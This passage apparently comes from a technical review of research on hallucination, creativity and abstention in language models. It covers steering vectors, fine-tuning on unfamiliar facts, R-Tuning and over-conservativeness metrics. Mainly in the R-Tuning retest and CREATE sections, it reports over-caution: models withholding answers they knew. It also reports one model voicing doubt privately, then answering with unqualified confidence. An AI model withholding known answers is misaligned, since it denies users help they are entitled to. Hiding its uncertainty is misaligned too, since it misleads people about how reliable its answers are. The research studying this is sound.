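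In other corrections, the original answer was not false. Qwen originally answered "1645", the right year, when asked in which decade the New Model Army was created. After the ablation it answered "1640s", which was marked correct. It also changed its answer from "clothing" to "skirt" when asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of. Llama's original answer to a question about a film's release date was the fragment "A 2018 film by". Without a count of such cases, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better recall and how much from answering in the expected form.

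The prompt told the models to answer "using a single word or phrase" and did not offer them the option of abstaining. The score is therefore R, the share of right answers, with all other responses counted together. The experiment shows that the models retrieved more right answers, but not that they became less likely to invent an answer when they had none, as they might with Dr Venn.

### Steering towards and away from creativity

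In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues looked for a direction inside the model that corresponds to creative writing. They took 50 sets of cue words and gave the model two prompts for each: the original one, which demands an unconventional story, and a standard one, which asks for a straightforward story with the same words. For each response they averaged the residual stream at one layer over all its tokens. The steering vector is the difference between the two group averages:

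v = (average over creative responses) − (average over standard responses).

While the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector at every new token:

h ← h + αv,

where h is the residual stream and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards creative writing and a negative α pushes it away. They chose the layer where steering changed the surprise score most and most consistently, which was layer 14 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen.

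The paper's main plot rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, so small and large effects look the same size. The appendix gives the actual values, some of which appear below. "Correct" is the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly.

| α | Llama, correct | Llama, surprise | Qwen, correct | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
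| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

The top half of the table is the stronger evidence. Pushing a model hard in almost any direction can damage it, which could explain the fall in accuracy at +2. The rise of 4 or 5 percentage points at −2 is much harder to explain as damage, but the surprise score there also fell by about a quarter in both models.

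Positive values of α reduced Qwen's accuracy and did little to make its stories more surprising. At α = +1, accuracy fell by 7.5 points and the stories became no more surprising. At +2, accuracy fell by 11.2 points and surprise rose by 5%. Glazer and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector of the same size, which would have shown how much of the accuracy loss came from the general damage done by adding any vector that large.

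They also built a hallucination vector in the same way, by subtracting the average for right answers from the average for wrong ones on 500 TriviaQA questions. Its cosine similarity with the creativity vector was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions would almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

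Random directions are a weak control, though, because averages of real activations tend to share features. Glazer and colleagues therefore added a direction that should be unrelated, the difference between positive and negative film reviews. In Llama, its cosines were near zero, at −0.07 with the creativity vector and −0.13 with the hallucination vector. In Qwen, they were −0.46 and −0.39, so some of Qwen's 0.74 alignment may also reflect general features of the text. The Llama result is clearer because its alignment of 0.69 is much stronger than the control's.

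### Inventing things, or avoiding the obvious

Both prompts behind the creativity vector ask for a story. The straightforward story about petrol and diesel also has made-up characters and events, so the subtraction largely removes invention and leaves the difference between an unusual story and a predictable one.

This suggests that the vector may instead represent a preference for unlikely continuations over likely ones. The most likely answer to a quiz question is usually the right one, so steering towards likely answers raises the score. Two further tests fit this interpretation. In one, the model lists unusual uses for everyday objects, and in the other it names words that are as unrelated as possible. Both tests reward unlikely answers without requiring false statements. Steering towards creativity raised Llama's score on the first from 19.3 to 28.6, and steering towards factual accuracy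 lowered Qwen's score on the second from 68.1 to 60.7.

The two readings predict different results on TruthfulQA, where the obvious answer is often a popular myth. If creativity and hallucination share a mechanism for making things up, steering away from creativity should improve accuracy there as well. If the vector only represents a preference for unlikely answers, the same steering should make the model repeat more myths. Glazer and colleagues did not test this.

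### Whether the trade-off is structural

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "a structural property of how these models internally represent and generate text". That is a reasonable description of the steering results for these two trained models, but it goes too far as a claim about what language models can do.

The experiments apply each intervention equally to every prompt, which guarantees a trade-off if a component helps with stories and hurts with quizzes. If Llama instead ran with α = −2 on factual questions and α = 0 on stories, then according to the table it would answer 54.2% of the questions correctly and keep its surprise score of 0.051. Qwen would get 50.0% and keep its 0.079. Both models would improve on factual questions without getting worse at stories. The only new requirement is to tell a quiz question from a request for a story, which is rarely difficult.

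Seen this way, both models answer questions less accurately than they could, because they don't fully turn off a creative tendency. The argument from prompts shows that a model could separate story writing from factual recall, and the experiment shows that these two do so incompletely, which suggests that the cause is how they were trained. Glazer and colleagues propose remedies that fit this explanation, such as routing creative and factual requests through different parts of the model, or using a training objective that discourages the overlap.

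Both models are also small by current standards and have a similar design. A larger model might have room for more specialised parts, or the two tasks might share parts just as much. In either case, prompts that mix the tasks would be harder to handle. A historical novel, for example, needs accurate dates and an invented plot in the same paragraph, so no single value of α would suit it.

### Measuring creativity after reducing hallucination

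In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025), Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues tested three methods designed to reduce hallucination and found that each affected creativity differently. They had expected all three to make models less creative, as would happen if fewer hallucinations generally meant less creativity.

- *Chain of verification* makes the model draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft, answer them, and then revise.
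- *Contrasting layers* compares the next-token predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one and boosts the tokens that gained probability in between. The idea is that factual knowledge enters the prediction late.
- *Retrieval* searches a collection of documents and adds the three best matches to the prompt.

The experiments used a story test and a programming test. The stories came from CS4 and were scored on the variety of their wording. The programming test, NeoCoder, has 199 competition problems, each with about 30 human solutions. Its score for divergent creativity is the share of techniques in the model's program that appear in none of the human solutions. The table gives the change relative to the same model without the method. The ranges cover different numbers of constraints, and a dash means no figure is available.

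| Model | Verification, programs | Verification, stories | Contrasting layers, programs | Contrasting layers, stories | Retrieval, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | +5 to +8% | −2.5 to −1% | about −8% | −3 to +1.5% |
| Llama 8B | +2 to +4% | +5 to +8% | −1 to −0.5% | −3 to −2% | down to −5% |
| Llama 70B | – | – | −1 to −0.5% | – | up to +3% |
| Mistral 7B | −3 to +2% | about +2% | −2.5 to +3% | −3 to −2% | −2.5 to +2.5% |
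| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2 to +4% | – | −1 to −0.5% | – | −0.5 to +1.5% |

Chain of verification mostly raised the creativity scores and contrasting layers mostly lowered them, while retrieval had no consistent effect. The test of retrieval was unfair, because the programming problems are framed as short narratives and the document collection, which consisted of tutorials and technical documentation, often contained nothing relevant to them. Banerjee and colleagues did not test retrieval on stories.

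Most of the effects are small, and the measures behind them are crude. The story score multiplies together the fractions of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in the text that are distinct. A story that never repeats a pair of words gets a perfect 1, even if it is incoherent. The score also tends to fall as a text gets longer, since longer texts repeat more phrases, so a method that merely shortened the stories would appear to make them more creative. In the programming test, the divergent score gives full credit for an unusual technique even if the program doesn't work. A separate score for programs that pass all their tests and obey the constraints hardly changed under any of the methods.

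Banerjee and colleagues also didn't test factual accuracy. For the claim that the methods reduce hallucination, they relied on earlier papers that used other models and tasks. Their results therefore can't show how much creativity is lost for a given gain in truthfulness. They do show that the effect on creativity differs between methods, and the direction of the difference makes sense. Contrasting layers changes every token the model writes, whatever the task, much like steering with a fixed α. Chain of verification has the model review a finished draft, which can improve stories as well as factual answers.

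To find out why contrasting layers hurt, they trained simple classifiers to predict from each layer's activity whether a program would be creative. The early layers, whose predictions the method subtracts, predicted it best. Amplifying the five most predictive layers and suppressing the five least predictive raised divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering the other scores. In Glazer and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the components that helped creativity and hurt recall are in layers 10 to 17, around the middle of both models. Creativity means something different in each paper, so the mechanisms may well be different too.

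### Being creative with true statements

Some creative work allows no invented facts. A scientist looking for hypotheses, for example, wants connections that nobody has noticed between things that exist. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CREATE to measure this kind of creativity. It has 931 questions, such as how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. The model should list as many good chains of connections as it can. One chain has three links: Vettel drove for the team Scuderia Toro Rosso, Max Verstappen also drove for it, and Verstappen is Piquet's partner.

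The score for a list, called creative utility, adds up the chains in an order chosen to make the total as high as possible:

s = Σᵢ γ^(i−1) · fᵢ · dᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the quality of chain i, rated from 1 to 5 by its weakest link, or zero if any link is false. A link is strong if few people or things share it, so having the same stepfather counts for more than having attended the same university. dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the chain differs from the most similar one already counted. γ represents the user's patience, and at γ = 0.9 each further chain counts for 10% less than the one before.

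Wadhwa and colleagues also computed the score without the rule that false links make a chain worthless. The comparison at γ = 0.9 is:

| Model | False links allowed | Only fully true chains | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.30 | 13.41 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.70 | 10.41 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.92 | 9.05 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort | 15.12 | 10.01 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.89 | 8.73 | 37% |
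| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 9.55 | 5.52 | 42% |

Removing chains from a list can only lower a score that adds chains up, so every model's score had to fall, whatever the relation between creativity and truth. The fall is therefore not evidence of the trade-off between utility and factuality that they describe. The differences between models are more informative. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 without the truth requirement, but lower with it. A test of creativity that doesn't check facts would reward a model for making things up fluently.

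The measured falls are probably too large, because the language model that judged the links was strict. On 346 links that one of the researchers had checked by web search, it rejected 94% of the false ones but accepted only 77% of the true ones. If its errors were independent, it would accept a chain of three true links only 46% of the time (0.77³). It had particular trouble with obscure people and works, which original answers are likely to involve. Some of the apparent conflict between creativity and truth may therefore come from the judge mistaking unfamiliar facts for false ones.

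Changing the prompt better shows what happens within a single model. Wadhwa and colleagues added an instruction to "be creative" to the prompts of eight models. In seven of them, the average number of fully true chains per question changed by 0.3 or less. In Qwen3-30B, it fell from 5.1 to 3.9. This is only mild evidence that originality and truth are compatible, since the instruction hardly changed the creativity scores either. Asking a model for a second, different set of answers took more computing but had a much larger effect. With GPT-5-mini, it raised creative utility from 8.5 to 14.2 and the number of fully true chains from 7.9 to 16.4.

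Caution also lowered some models' scores. Wadhwa and colleagues say that Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst among the leading models partly because it tended to avoid answers that might be false. Claude Haiku 4.5 used much of its reasoning for verification and averaged 2.8 fully true chains per question, against 17.8 for GPT-5. These averages don't show how many of the missing chains Haiku could have given but withheld. Its caution was also not very effective. Asked to connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar to a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Haiku repeatedly expressed uncertainty in its reasoning about who belonged to the academy. It then listed six chains without expressing any doubt, including one that ran through unnamed "Distinguished Editors".

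### A theorem about range and error

The experiments leave open whether a model could combine a wide range of output with perfect accuracy even in principle. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that under certain assumptions it could not. They treat the truth as an unknown, infinite set K of valid statements. The learner knows a list of candidate sets, one of which is K, and sees random examples from K. From these it must learn to produce valid statements that it has not seen before. They require two things as the number of examples grows:

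- *Consistency*: the probability that the learner can output anything outside K goes to zero.
- *Breadth*: the probability that it can output every unseen statement in K goes to one.

For most interesting lists of candidates, no learner that writes token by token can achieve both.

In a small example, the statements are whole numbers. All negative numbers are valid, and so are positive ones up to some limit, but the learner doesn't know the limit, and there may be none. After many examples, the largest number it has seen is 40. If the limit is 40, saying "41" is a hallucination. If there is no limit, never saying "41" is a failure of breadth. More examples don't settle whether there is a limit, because any finite set of them is consistent with both possibilities. A learner that always assumes the lowest limit that fits its examples will never cover all the valid numbers if there is no limit,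 and one that assumes there is no limit will keep making errors if there is one.

A learner can avoid errors by giving up breadth. If it produces only negative numbers, it never makes a mistake and can always produce new ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already proved that error-free generation without breadth is possible for any countable list of candidates. The other solution is to provide examples of invalid statements. For instance, labeling 41 as invalid gives the learner evidence that there is a limit. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both valid and invalid examples, a learner can achieve consistency and breadth together for every countable list.

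Breadth in the theorem means covering all valid statements, not originality or fiction, so the theorem doesn't show that creative models must hallucinate. It also doesn't show whether writing novels harms factual recall, because the framework has no separate category for stories and counts a made-up sentence as either part of K, the set of valid statements, or an error.

Both conditions are also far stricter than users need. A single missing statement violates breadth, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that allowing any finite number of omissions doesn't help a learner whose output eventually stops changing. Any nonzero probability of a false statement violates consistency. An ordinary language model fails this condition because it gives every token some probability. We therefore can't infer from the theorem whether a trained model will be wrong once in ten answers or once in a billion. Kleinberg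 and Wei later designed a learner that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial part of K.

An assistant also only has to answer the question it is asked, and it can say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, so it doesn't need to be able to state every truth. In the theorem's terms, abstaining gives up breadth to keep consistency, as the learner does when it produces only negative numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues see their result as an argument for post-training with human feedback. A rater who rejects a fabricated biography supplies an example marked as invalid, which pretraining text rarely does.

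## Supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts and on "I don't know"

A human rater can reject a fabricated biography, but supervised fine-tuning only gives a model responses to imitate. What the model learns from a response depends on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

Suppose a fine-tuning example asks "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?" and gives the correct answer, Miami. If the model learned this in pretraining, the example trains it to recall a fact. Otherwise, the example trains it to name a city without knowing whether the city is right. The model can reduce its loss by memorising this one birthplace, but it may also become more likely to name a city when asked about other people it has read nothing about. If the target answer is instead "I don't know", a model that lacks the answer learns to admit it, but a model that knows the answer learns to withhold it.

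So the same example can be good for one model and bad for another. Kang and colleagues found evidence for both effects in 2024. When a fine-tuned model was asked a question beyond its knowledge, its response resembled the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

### What learning new facts does to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the harm from unfamiliar answers in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's base model PaLM 2-S and short questions built from the database Wikidata. The test was closed-book, so the model had to answer from memory. No fact appeared in both the training and the test questions, so changes in the test score mainly reflected how well the model could still use what it had learned in pretraining.

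To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question using ten prompts, each containing a different set of four sample questions and answers. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, generated by taking the most likely token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each question into one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
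|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, always paired with the correct answer. They trained the model on each set for 50 passes, by which time it reproduced every training answer. Its score on separate development questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes.

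The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. At the early peak it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to the test score. After 50 passes, the same examples were clearly harmful. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples),

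with accuracy in percent. In a set that is half Unknown, going on to learn that half should therefore cost about 4.2 points. The measured fall between the early peak and the end of training was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The models always answered, so every right answer lost became a wrong one, and W rose by the same amount.

Training only on Unknown examples reduced accuracy even on facts the model had recalled reliably, from 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall score, 43.6% against 40.5% for HighlyKnown ones, apparently because it gave the model practice at retrieving facts it could only sometimes recall.

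Fifty passes is far more than developers normally use, and stopping early avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues point out that early stopping is harder when one training run covers many tasks that peak at different times. Ordinary instruction-tuned models do seem to lose some facts. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave models ten sample questions and counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer. The base version of Mistral-7B scored 42.6% and its instruction-tuned version 30.8%. The much larger Falcon-180B scored 55.0% and 51.6%. Instruction tuning changes many things at once, so these gaps can't be attributed entirely to new facts.

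### Forgetting facts, or learning to guess

Gekhman and colleagues thought their models had learned to give answers without the knowledge to support them. Their evidence was that training on new facts of one kind ("Where is X located?") also reduced accuracy on other kinds ("Who founded Y?"). In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against the alternative that new facts overwrite old facts the model stores in a similar way.

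They invented facts about places and varied only the names, using either realistic ones such as "Bergadena" or random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of new facts, while the identifiers caused almost none, even with a million of them. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If the model were simply learning to guess, both kinds of name should have caused similar damage.

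This is good evidence that overlap between names causes most of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence about guessing, because a habit of guessing would not make a model forget where Milan is. The habit would show up on questions the model can't answer, and neither team's main experiments gave the models a reason to abstain. The results therefore don't contradict Kang and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar questions.

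If overwriting is the problem, a training method that protects old facts should help. Kaplan and colleagues tried two such methods, mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts.

The first method freezes part of the model. Training only the attention heads let the model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts. The second, self-distillation, is for developers who want the model to learn the new facts. It has three steps:

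1. Train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format.
2. Keep a frozen copy of this model as a "teacher".
3. Continue training on all the facts, with an added penalty when the model's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's.

The total penalty is

L = L(task) + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and λ, here 1, sets the strength.

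| What was trained | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP blocks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention heads only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | about 93% or more | about 91% |
| All parameters, no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Methods that kept the model's parameters near their old values left accuracy on old facts at 78% to 84%, and worked less well than constraining the model's outputs.

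Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. A larger language model judged the quality of the answers by comparing them with those of a reference model.

| Training on Alpaca | Responses preferred | Old facts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
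| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention heads only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation kept more facts and gave slightly better responses than ordinary fine-tuning, so here the loss of facts came from the method. Freezing kept the most facts but lowered response quality by 3.3 points. The preference figures come from the fourth pass and the fact scores from the end of training, so the two columns describe the models at different points in training. The model is also small, and the 1.8-point lead in preference may not hold elsewhere.

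### Training on claims the model believes

A developer can also keep the training method and change the examples. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) did this for longer answers (biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms). It compared training on text from Wikipedia with training on the model's own writing, filtered in one of two ways to remove doubtful claims. The external filter kept a claim if the Wikipedia article supported it. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. If the filter removed every claim, the training response became an apology for not knowing.

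The table shows the results for biographies by Mistral-7B. "Claims" is the average number in responses that did not abstain.

| Training text | Claims supported | Claims | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

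Training on Wikipedia, the most accurate text, produced the least accurate model. The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows, which both use facts from Wikipedia but differ in whether the model seems to treat them as true. Familiar facts worked better, as in the short-answer experiments.

The model also wrote far less. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 19 supported claims per biography before training and 8 after it, while unsupported claims fell from about 44 to fewer than 3. Much of the shortening was deliberate, because the researchers capped the number of claims in the training texts to make all versions equally long. We therefore can't tell from these results how much detail the internal filter itself removes. The filter will probably also let through popular myths that the model firmly believes.

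### R-Tuning

The other half of the problem is teaching a model to say "I don't know" without teaching it to withhold what it knows. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed a simple recipe:

1. Ask the untrained model every question in the training set once.
2. Put the questions it gets right in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set.
3. In the main version, keep the correct answer for every question and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. In the replacement version, swap the answers in the uncertain set for phrases such as "It is not known".
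4. Fine-tune on the result in the ordinary way.

The main version still answers every question, so the user loses no correct guesses and can decide what to do with doubtful answers. Zhang and colleagues measured its average precision, which is high when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. With LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, it scored 68.9 on exam questions from the MMLU test, against 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. On questions from unfamiliar domains of another test, ParaRel, it scored 77.3 against 64.1. One smaller model scored slightly lower on those ParaRel questions than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

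A variant needs no correct answers for sorting the questions. It asks each question ten times and computes the entropy

u = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. If all ten agree, u is zero. The half of the questions with the highest u get "I am unsure". This worked about as well or better in most tests, though it would treat a consistently repeated myth as certain.

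The replacement version is the one that abstains. Zhang and colleagues reported its accuracy on the questions it answered, and by that measure it clearly succeeded. On ParaRel, LLaMA-13B trained this way got 87.1% of its answers right, against 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Their figures also give the results as shares of all questions, and these look less favourable.

| Test, LLaMA-13B | Untrained: right | Ordinary fine-tuning: right | R-Tuning: right | R-Tuning: wrong | R-Tuning: abstained |
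|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains as training | 41.5% | 66.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| ParaRel, new domains | 34.5% | 41.8% | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MMLU, same subjects as training | 41.4% | 43.0% | 24.4% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 47.6% | 51.2% | 32.5% | 15.8% | 51.7% |

On ParaRel's familiar domains, R-Tuning lowered the shares of both wrong and right answers by 28 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B answered fewer than one in ten MMLU questions after R-Tuning, but it knew few answers that it could withhold. Before training, it had scored 26.8% on the test, where random guessing gets 25%.

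Both versions also declined or flagged nearly all questions with no answer, such as how long a "Leogoteo", an invented creature, lives in the wild. But those tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that always abstained would have scored perfectly.

### The retest on newer models

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their own reinforcement-learning method with R-Tuning. They used the replacement version of R-Tuning to train two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on Natural Questions. They then tested the models on that set, TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science). "Before" means the same model with a prompt that let it abstain when uncertain.

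| Model and test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7% → 24.8% | 55.3% → 18.4% | 6.0% → 56.8% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 71.6% → 55.4% | 27.1% → 8.7% | 1.3% → 35.9% |
| Llama, BioASQ | 55.8% → 27.9% | 43.9% → 6.5% | 0.3% → 65.6% |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 81.7% → 10.3% | 18.0% → 1.9% | 0.3% → 87.8% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0% → 9.3% | 44.5% → 3.3% | 32.5% → 87.4% |
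| Qwen, TriviaQA | 49.7% → 35.4% | 33.3% → 4.5% | 17.0% → 60.1% |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.2% → 22.7% | 35.0% → 2.1% | 21.8% → 75.2% |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 88.0% → 52.6% | 11.1% → 2.4% | 0.9% → 45.0% |

On Natural Questions, training reduced Qwen's right answers by 13.7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 41.2. About a quarter of the answers it stopped giving were right, compared with a third of all its answers before training, so the answers it withheld were somewhat less accurate than its average. Some users would accept losing those right answers to avoid the wrong ones, although the model now answers only one question in eight.

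Llama's result on ARC-Challenge is much worse. About 82% of the answers it replaced with abstentions had been right, the same as its accuracy before training, so it was abstaining almost as if at random. Lucky guesses can't account for most of these correct answers. Even if Llama had been choosing blindly between two options whenever it was unsure, luck would explain only about 18 of its original 81.7 points of accuracy, so at least 53 points of the loss must come from withholding answers it knew.

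Gao and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older method does badly, and training on a single set of questions is a hard test of it. Zhang and colleagues had trained on five varied sets and found that the ability to flag doubtful answers carried over to new tests. Still, unfamiliar questions can't explain the losses on Natural Questions itself.

### Why fixed labels overshoot

R-Tuning decides what the model knows before training and never revises the decision. Gao and colleagues argue that such labels go out of date, because what a model can answer changes during training. The ParaRel results fit this well. LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% of the questions correctly at the outset, which is when the method assigned its labels, but ordinary fine-tuning on similar questions raised this to 66.5%. R-Tuning would have labelled many of the questions in between as unknown. (Some of those 25 points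 may reflect better guessing, since the questions cover a limited number of relations.)

A single attempt is also a poor test of knowledge. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 40% of the questions were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown, meaning that one attempt's success depended on the sample questions in the prompt or on chance. A model that misses such a question once gets the same label as a model that has no knowledge of the subject.

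The number of "I don't know" labels matters too. Before training, Qwen failed to answer 77% of the Natural Questions test correctly. Suppose the same share of training responses said "I don't know", and the model could not tell which questions those were. It would minimise its penalty by giving that phrase a 77% probability on every question. Gao and colleagues always took the most likely token in their tests, so such a model would abstain every time. A real model can partly tell the questions apart, but where it can't, it gives the most common response, which is "I don't know" because thousands of questions share it and each correct answer is different.

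More accurate labels of what a model doesn't know seem to help. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced answers with "I don't know", but only for Unknown questions, which the model had missed in all 170 attempts. When half the training set was Unknown, this changed the early-stopped model's results from 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong to about 36.3% right, 22.4% wrong and 41.3% abstained. The model avoided about five wrong answers for every right one it lost. The new labels also reduced the harm from long training. After 50 passes, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%, although it answered slightly fewer questions. The model and questions differ from those in the R-Tuning experiments, so careful probing may not fully explain the better result.

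### Measuring over-caution

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compared each model's answers before and after training, question by question. Their over-conservativeness score is

(questions right before and "I don't know" after) / (all questions right before).

A second score, prudence, is the percentage of the time that the trained model says "I don't know" to questions it did not answer correctly either before or after training. Both scores are needed because a model that always abstains gets a perfect 100% for prudence and the worst possible 100% for over-conservativeness.

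Like An and Xu's rule, the over-conservativeness score counts lucky guesses as known answers, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of lost answer. If training turned the guesser from the earlier example into the well-judged abstainer, the score would be 13%, compared with 46% if it became the over-cautious model. Zero is therefore the wrong target for a model that used to guess.

Yang and colleagues tested several ways of labelling 8,000 TriviaQA questions for Llama-2-Chat-13B, each based on ten sampled answers:

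- *Absolute* assigns "I don't know" only if none of the ten is right.
- *Confidence* does the same but adds a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain" to the answers it keeps, matched to how many of the ten were right.
- *Multisample* includes each question ten times and replaces only the wrong samples. A question the model gets right four times in ten appears with four answers and six admissions of ignorance.

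They also built two tests that come close to separating the two losses. One asks who wrote certain scientific papers published in 2023, which could not have been in the model's training data. The other has 1,000 easy questions that the model itself generated and answered correctly, so nearly every abstention is on a question the model could have answered correctly.

| Method | Prudence, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA | Prudence, unseen papers | Over-conservativeness, easy questions |
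|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 28.9% | 1.5% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% | 8.0% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 79.9% | 3.6% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 86.2% | 9.4% |

Labels that carried more information about the model's confidence gave better results. The model trained with confidence phrases abstained on about four in five of the unseen papers and withheld only 3.6% of the easy answers. The Absolute method, which only separates known from unknown, did worse on both. The 3.6% loss is much smaller than R-Tuning's in the retest. Both methods use supervised fine-tuning, so that technique does not always cause large losses of known answers.

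For comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the correct answers to all 8,000 of the same questions, including the roughly 25% it could hardly have known. Its accuracy on the easy questions fell from 100% to 87.7%, while every version that had learned to abstain stayed near 96%. In this experiment, training on unfamiliar answers reduced accuracy more than training the model to admit ignorance.

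Other kinds of helpfulness barely changed. GPT-4 rated responses to 1,320 requests, including summaries, code and creative writing, at 8.62 out of 10 before training and at 8.61 (confidence phrases) and 8.56 (Multisample) after it. Yang and colleagues left out the instruction that permits "I don't know", which they had used with the factual questions, so the ratings don't show whether including it would make responses such as stories worse.

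### Tracing abstention to training examples

If a few examples had an outsized effect on abstention, developers could fix those and leave the rest alone. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, searched for them with influence functions, which estimate what would happen to a behaviour if one training example counted slightly more. The influence of an example z is

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

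Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the penalty on that example, and ∇f is the direction of parameter change that would make abstention more likely on a set of unanswerable questions. H describes the curvature of the training penalty, and so how far the parameters would move. A positive score predicts that the example encourages abstention.

In one high-scoring example, the response declined to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In a low-scoring example, the question was whether two obscure pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compared them.

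Luo and colleagues then retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters after changing 2.5% of the data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples as admissions of ignorance made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were considerably larger than those from rewriting random examples.

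The scores rank single examples, but the experiments changed many at once. The results show that changing a small share of the labels can affect whether a model abstains, but not that any one example caused it to. Wrongly labelling a few per cent of the questions "I don't know" could therefore matter, particularly if those questions are influential.

### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described part of the mechanism behind such behaviour. They broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and traced how the features affect each other.

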